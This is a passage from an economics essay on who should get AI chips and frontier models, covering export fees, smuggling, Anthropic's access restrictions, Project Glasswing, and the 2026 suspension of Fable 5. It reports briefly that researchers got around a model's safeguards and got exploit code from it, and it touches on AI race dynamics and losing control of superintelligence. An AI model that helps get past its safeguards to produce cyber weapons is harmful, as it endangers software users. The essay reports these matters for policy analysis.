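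The example assumes that Nvidia would otherwise not have made the chip. If an American customer would have paid the same price for it, Nvidia gains nothing by selling it to China instead, and even a small harm makes the sale a mistake.

If the fee is meant as compensation, the money also goes to the wrong place. The Treasury collects it on behalf of the public, which bears part of any security risk. But an American start-up that waits longer for chips receives nothing, and neither does an allied country that faces a stronger Chinese military. Those who lose therefore have no reason to drop their objections, as they might if the fee covered their losses.

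A government that takes a share of the revenue from the chip sales it licenses has a reason to approve too many of them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials worry about trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. It also suggests that Congress may want to examine whether the government has the authority to collect the money.

### Giving American buyers first call

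In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Chipmakers would have had to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or about two dozen other "countries of concern". Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* explains that a company seeking an export licence would have had to certify that it had publicly given Americans a right of first refusal. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the company would also have had to fill its outstanding American orders and could not have offered foreign buyers a better price.

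The Senate passed the amendment in October 2025, but congressional leaders left it out of the final bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. The January 2026 rule includes a softer version, which requires exporters to show that their sales won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Banks claims in a statement from his office (2026) that the rule contains the act's core principles, but the rule doesn't require Nvidia to offer any particular chip to an American customer first.

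Supporters say American companies shouldn't have to queue behind Chinese technology giants. First call would solve that problem. If an American company would pay 35 for a chip that costs 30, and lacks one only because Nvidia has a backlog, it would accept the offer and the chip would stay in the United States.

First call does much less to prevent the harm from stronger competitors. Suppose ten American AI companies would each lose 2 if Tencent got the chip, and the one that most needs another chip values it at 25. That company would pay up to 27, so if the price is 30, it declines and the chip goes to Tencent. Americans then receive 30 in revenue and lose 20, for a net gain of 10. They would have gained 25, or 15 more, if the company had taken the chip. Together, the ten companies would have paid up to 45 for one of them to get it, but each would rather leave the purchase to someone else.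 With hundreds of thousands of chips on offer, no single company could afford to block the sales.

Giving American customers first call on chips also does nothing to protect security once those customers have enough. Sales to China would then go ahead no matter how dangerous the buyer was.

Critics think the act would have hurt American chipmakers for little benefit. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* objects that the act covered older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Few American AI companies would want those chips, so keeping them in the country would not relieve a shortage. Making Chinese buyers wait while Americans decide would also give them another reason to choose a Chinese supplier. The objection is weaker for chips that Americans are waiting for.

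Congress has since turned to direct limits on sales. Faisal reports that on 3 December 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to attach three other bills to the new defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. As of 4 December, none of the three was law.

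### Smuggling and rented computing

Chips licensed for sale to one buyer may end up serving someone else. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Nvidia says it didn't knowingly sell to any company that diverted chips to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

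Even licensed sales may involve unreliable intermediaries. Mast said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called "fake companies". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices. Neither company replied to CNBC's request for comment.

Smuggling makes a sale to a safe buyer more dangerous and a refusal less effective. If a chip causes 10 units of harm at a commercial company and 100 at a military laboratory, a 10% chance of diversion to the laboratory raises the expected harm of selling to the company from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. But if a company that BIS turns down can get 30% of the chips it wanted on the black market, the refusal denies it only the other 70%. Supporters of sales can therefore use smuggling as an argument for licensing, and opponents can use it as an argument for enforcement.

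A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. For the licensor, renting has some advantages over a sale. The data centre's operator can record what the customer does and cut off its access in a crisis, while the United States can't easily recover a chip in Shenzhen. But a customer that trains an AI model on the chips can take the finished model home, and cutting off access afterwards won't undo that. The harm table should therefore list who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

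BIS moved against this practice with a new rule on 16 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who faced questions about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict remote access.

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia has said it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American audits. Tracking can reveal that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but a customer in China can also use a chip remotely while it stays in Malaysia, so the data centre also has to check who its customers are.

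Tracking would also make deposits more practical. Suppose a buyer can make $15,000 by reselling a chip to a smuggler, but loses its deposit if BIS finds out. If BIS catches half of all diversions, a deposit of just over $30,000 per chip removes the expected profit. If it catches a tenth, the deposit has to exceed $150,000, several times the assumed price of the chip.

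## Deciding who gets frontier models and dangerous capabilities

Nvidia hands over the chips it sells, but the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) usually keeps the model and sells access to it over the internet. The developer can serve one customer or a hundred million with the same model, and can cut any of them off later. Its main decisions are therefore who gets access, how early and with which safeguards.

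Five decisions from 2025 and 2026 show how developers and the US government have chosen:

| Decision | Who decided | Who stood to gain | Who lost | Who had no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the coding start-up Windsurf's access to Claude, June 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Windsurf | Windsurf's users |
| Barring Chinese-owned companies from Claude, September 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic, American security | The barred companies | Their customers |
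| Limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, April 2026 | Anthropic | Those chosen, and users of their software | Competitors left out | Small software makers, the public |
| Restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | The public, if the models were dangerous | All customers | Customers, allied governments |
| Limiting the first release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Early partners, the public if testing found dangers | Customers who had to wait | Customers who had to wait |

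### Refusing a buyer because of its owner

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. Windsurf was still independent at the time, as far as anyone publicly knew, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). The purchase later fell through.

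The theory predicts this kind of refusal. Suppose Windsurf would pay 10 for access that costs Anthropic 6 to provide. Anthropic earns 4 if Windsurf is independent. But if OpenAI owns Windsurf and the sale strengthens OpenAI enough to cost Anthropic 5, Anthropic loses 1 overall and should refuse or charge more. Kaplan also mentioned limited computing resources, though, so Anthropic may have had other customers for the same capacity and given up little by refusing. We can tell that the expected owner mattered to Anthropic, but not how much.

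The September 2025 rule covered many more buyers. Anthropic complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese companies were reaching its models through subsidiaries in other countries. It therefore barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or another unsupported region, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Anthropic's stated reason is that those countries' laws can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services.

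Buyers have no reason to admit that they are dangerous, so Anthropic based its rule on ownership, which it could check. Ownership is a crude guide to danger, because the rule excludes a harmless games company with 51% Chinese ownership but admits a dangerous company with 49%.

Anthropic also worried about *distillation*, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. A small risk of this can justify refusing a whole group of customers. Suppose each customer brings in a profit of 2, and one in a hundred would use the outputs to build a competing model that costs Anthropic 300. The expected loss per customer is 3, so Anthropic does better to refuse all hundred, including the 99 harmless ones.

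Distillation also spreads a model's abilities to people who never bought access, because the distiller can sell the new model or give it away. The harm from serving a customer then depends on whom that customer will supply. Refusing the customer prevents that harm only if they can't get the same outputs through someone else's account or a similar model. A distilled model would compete with Claude as well as help a foreign military, so the ban served both Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated security aim.

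### Giving defenders a head start

Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which is useful both for fixing them and for breaking in. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic worried the model would make large-scale attacks more likely. In April 2026, the company gave it only to selected organisations, to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and two competing security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and mentions over 40 other organisations.

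Many of those left out gain from this. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, everybody who uses the product is safer, so the harm is negative, and the theory predicts that buyers will pay for too little of the work. Suppose a group that maintains free software would gain 5 from checking its code, at a cost of 8, while its users would gain 20. The group won't pay for the check, although the total gain exceeds the cost by 17. A subsidy of just over 3 would make the check worthwhile for the group. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. That fits the theory, though free credits are also a common way to win customers.

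The prediction that losers will pay does not seem to hold. A seller following the 1996 procedure would have threatened to give Palo Alto Networks exclusive access if CrowdStrike refused to pay, and made the matching threat to Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic instead announced one price for all participants, and there is no public sign that anyone paid to keep a competitor out. It even supplied Google, which competes with it at least as directly as Windsurf did. Google's software has so many users that Anthropic may have cared more about securing it than about the help this gave a rival.

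Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. It estimates that a major attack on most partners could affect over 100 million people. Favouring such partners makes sense if every extra participant adds some risk of theft or misuse. Suppose misuse would do 1,000 units of harm and each participant has a one in 1,000 chance of causing it. Admitting a participant then does 1 unit of harm on average, so a power company should get in if its access is worth 20 units to itself and its customers, but a small shop whose access is worth 0.5 should not.

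This balance changes with time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Once attackers can use those models, excluding the small shop protects nobody and leaves it with weaker defences. The value of the head start also depends on how many repairs defenders finish before then, and Anthropic said that checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools, but it had admitted about 200, and the later Mythos 5.1 was still limited to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

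### A nationality rule that shut out everyone

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and had fewer. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

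A rule based on the buyer's identity works only if the seller can identify buyers. Suppose American customers gain 60 from a model and foreign customers gain 30, but foreign access does 40 of harm. The total is 50 with no rule and 60 if only Americans have access, so banning foreigners is worthwhile. But if the developer can't tell who is foreign and has to cut off everyone, the total is 0. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also excluded cyber defenders in allied countries. Their work can protect Americans too.

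The two sides disagreed about how much harm the order prevented. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had less reason than a competitor to exaggerate the danger.

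Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same code. A harm table measures harm relative to the status quo, so if attackers could already get this help elsewhere, Fable 5 added almost no harm. The government's better argument was that a method that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public Mythos 5's abilities, because the two are the same model underneath. No tester had found such a method, but Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that somebody probably would eventually.

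Danger may not have been the only motive. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities, and that it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over Pentagon work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people blamed that dispute for the order, while others said Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. Glasswing's reason for delay was also to give defenders time, and here the defender was the government.

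On 26 June the department allowed Mythos 5 to go to named organisations and their foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. Anthropic could enforce a list of names but not a restriction based on nationality. The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, with a new filter that blocks Amazon's method over 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power. It had offered some of this before the order, so the government's power to block the models can explain only part of what Anthropic promised.

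### OpenAI's first customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that control was tighter than OpenAI had expected, that the government approved each customer, and that there were about 20 partners at launch. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become normal because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

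*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the action against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing, but a company that refused a "voluntary" request could now expect to lose its market. This resembles a participation threat, made by a regulator instead of a seller, and it was believable because the government had just carried it out. But the argument explains only part of OpenAI's conduct, because Axios reports that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month and so was cooperating before the order against Anthropic.

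Early access can be worth more to a customer when a rival doesn't have it. The think tank imagines the government treating the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Each party would then want to get onto the list and keep the other off it. This is pre-emptive bidding, with political influence in place of money. In practice, GPT-5.6 customers waited only until early July, when the government cleared a broad launch. But outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism. In October the government still hadn't published its framework for future models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

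### Where the theory fits badly

In the basic model, the asset leaves the seller and goes to one owner. A developer that sells access to an AI model keeps the model and can even use it to compete with its customers. But it can withdraw that access only while the *weights*, the numbers that make up the AI model, stay on its servers. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Publishing is therefore like an irreversible sale to every possible owner at once, and the developer should compare it with the most harmful row of the table.

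Most of the people at risk from a frontier model have no part in deciding who gets it. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and many more depend on software that someone might attack with a similar model. They can't bid, and no developer can get consent from all of them. A government can act for them, but it also has its own disputes and systems to protect, and American officials don't represent people in Seoul or Nairobi.

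Developers also have private information about how dangerous their models are, which outside tests can help reveal. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging methods that get around safeguards. It would score how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first score measures harm relative to the status quo, which the two sides disputed in June. Independent testers will need to apply the scale, since each developer has a reason to give its own model a low score.

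No court can enforce payments between rival states. So if the United States wanted to persuade China not to build a dangerous model, it would do better to offer a concession it could withdraw, as in the earlier missile deal, than to offer cash. It would still need a way to tell if China broke the deal.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

People who fear a dangerous capability sometimes argue that a careful party should acquire it because otherwise a reckless or hostile one will. This argument for pre-emption is sound when one party's purchase prevents another's. If BSN had bought Perrier, the Agnellis couldn't have owned it. But building an AI model doesn't stop anyone else from building one.

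A careful developer should therefore count only the harm that its own work prevents. Let H be the harm if the worse party gets the capability, p the chance of that if the careful developer holds back, and q the chance if it goes ahead. The benefit of pre-emption is (p − q) × H. Suppose H is 100, p is 60% and q is 50%. Going ahead lowers the expected harm from 60 to 50, a benefit of 10. If the risks of the careful developer's own project exceed its other benefits by 15, the developer should hold back, but it would wrongly go ahead if it credited itself with preventing the full 60. And if its progress helps the worse party, through distillation or just by showing what is possible, q can be larger than p.

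Acquiring a capability first can also reduce H. If defenders use the head start to repair software, the worse party's model might do harm of 70 instead of 100. If that party has a 60% chance of succeeding either way, expected harm falls by 18, which outweighs the 15. Anthropic's case for Glasswing relies mostly on this effect. It expected others to catch up within a year whatever it did, so its case depends on how many serious flaws defenders fix before then.

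Two developers that each consider the other reckless can both make this argument, so both will go ahead, like two bidders who each offer what the asset is worth to them plus the harm they expect if the other wins. The winner's extra payment in an auction isn't lost, because it goes to the seller, but in a race both developers spend the money and also expose people outside the race to a risk of disaster.

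Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument as it applies to states and *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Supporters of a race say superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States must get it before China does. Katzke and Futerman agree that it would give this advantage but conclude that the United States should not race, because a rival facing permanent defeat would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They also argue that losing control of such a system would be as dangerous as an enemy having it, and that even a controlled one could give its operators enough power to end democracy at home. In the harm table's terms, winning may have a negative stand-alone value.

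They conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected the other to. The outcome therefore depends on whether each state can verify the other's restraint, since one that can't may still race. The conclusion also depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, so it applies poorly to a model that finds software flaws, which wouldn't win a war outright and has immediate defensive uses.

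### Does it matter who wins the race?

Formal models of AI races mostly leave out the question of who gets frontier models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Developing the more advanced technology carries a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

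In the model, a firm gains by continuing while its rival stands still if the percentage rise in its profits exceeds the added risk of disaster. If another month would raise profits by 3% and add a 2% risk, the firm continues. At a 4% risk, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where the added risk equals the percentage rise in profits. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain. This fits a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would prefer a slowdown if competitors joined but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

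The two firms are interchangeable, however. Each loses more the further ahead its rival is, but would lose the same to any rival at that level, and the risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the leader is. The model therefore can't represent a "worse" developer. That makes its result more worrying, because ordinary competition for profit is enough to produce a dangerous race. To test the "someone worse" argument, an economist would have to let the risk or the loser's payoff depend on which firm leads.

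*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may start with unequal abilities. Each chooses between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model uses one value for the winner's advantage, whichever state wins, and another for the harm a catastrophe would do to both. If the states fear a rival's advantage more than the catastrophe, both race. The paper calls this outcome "Preemption", and it is most likely when the states' abilities are nearly equal. A state in this model cares whether it wins, but losing to one rival is no worse than losing to another.

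*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a different kind of race, between the falling cost of automating work and the cost of having humans check it. Companies gain by using unverified AI work, while others bear part of the harm from its hidden errors. That harm comes from how companies deploy AI, and the paper doesn't model a contest in which losers care who wins.

None of these papers applies the 1996 mechanism to AI, and it is unclear whether any other published work does. Fudenberg and Koh's review of related work covers patent races, wars of attrition, contests and AI risk, but no research on identity-dependent harm. The mechanism's lessons for frontier models are therefore still extrapolated from patents and weapons. A useful application would need at least three developers or states, because with only two, neither can choose which rival to lose to. BSN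 had that choice when it backed Nestlé against the Agnellis.
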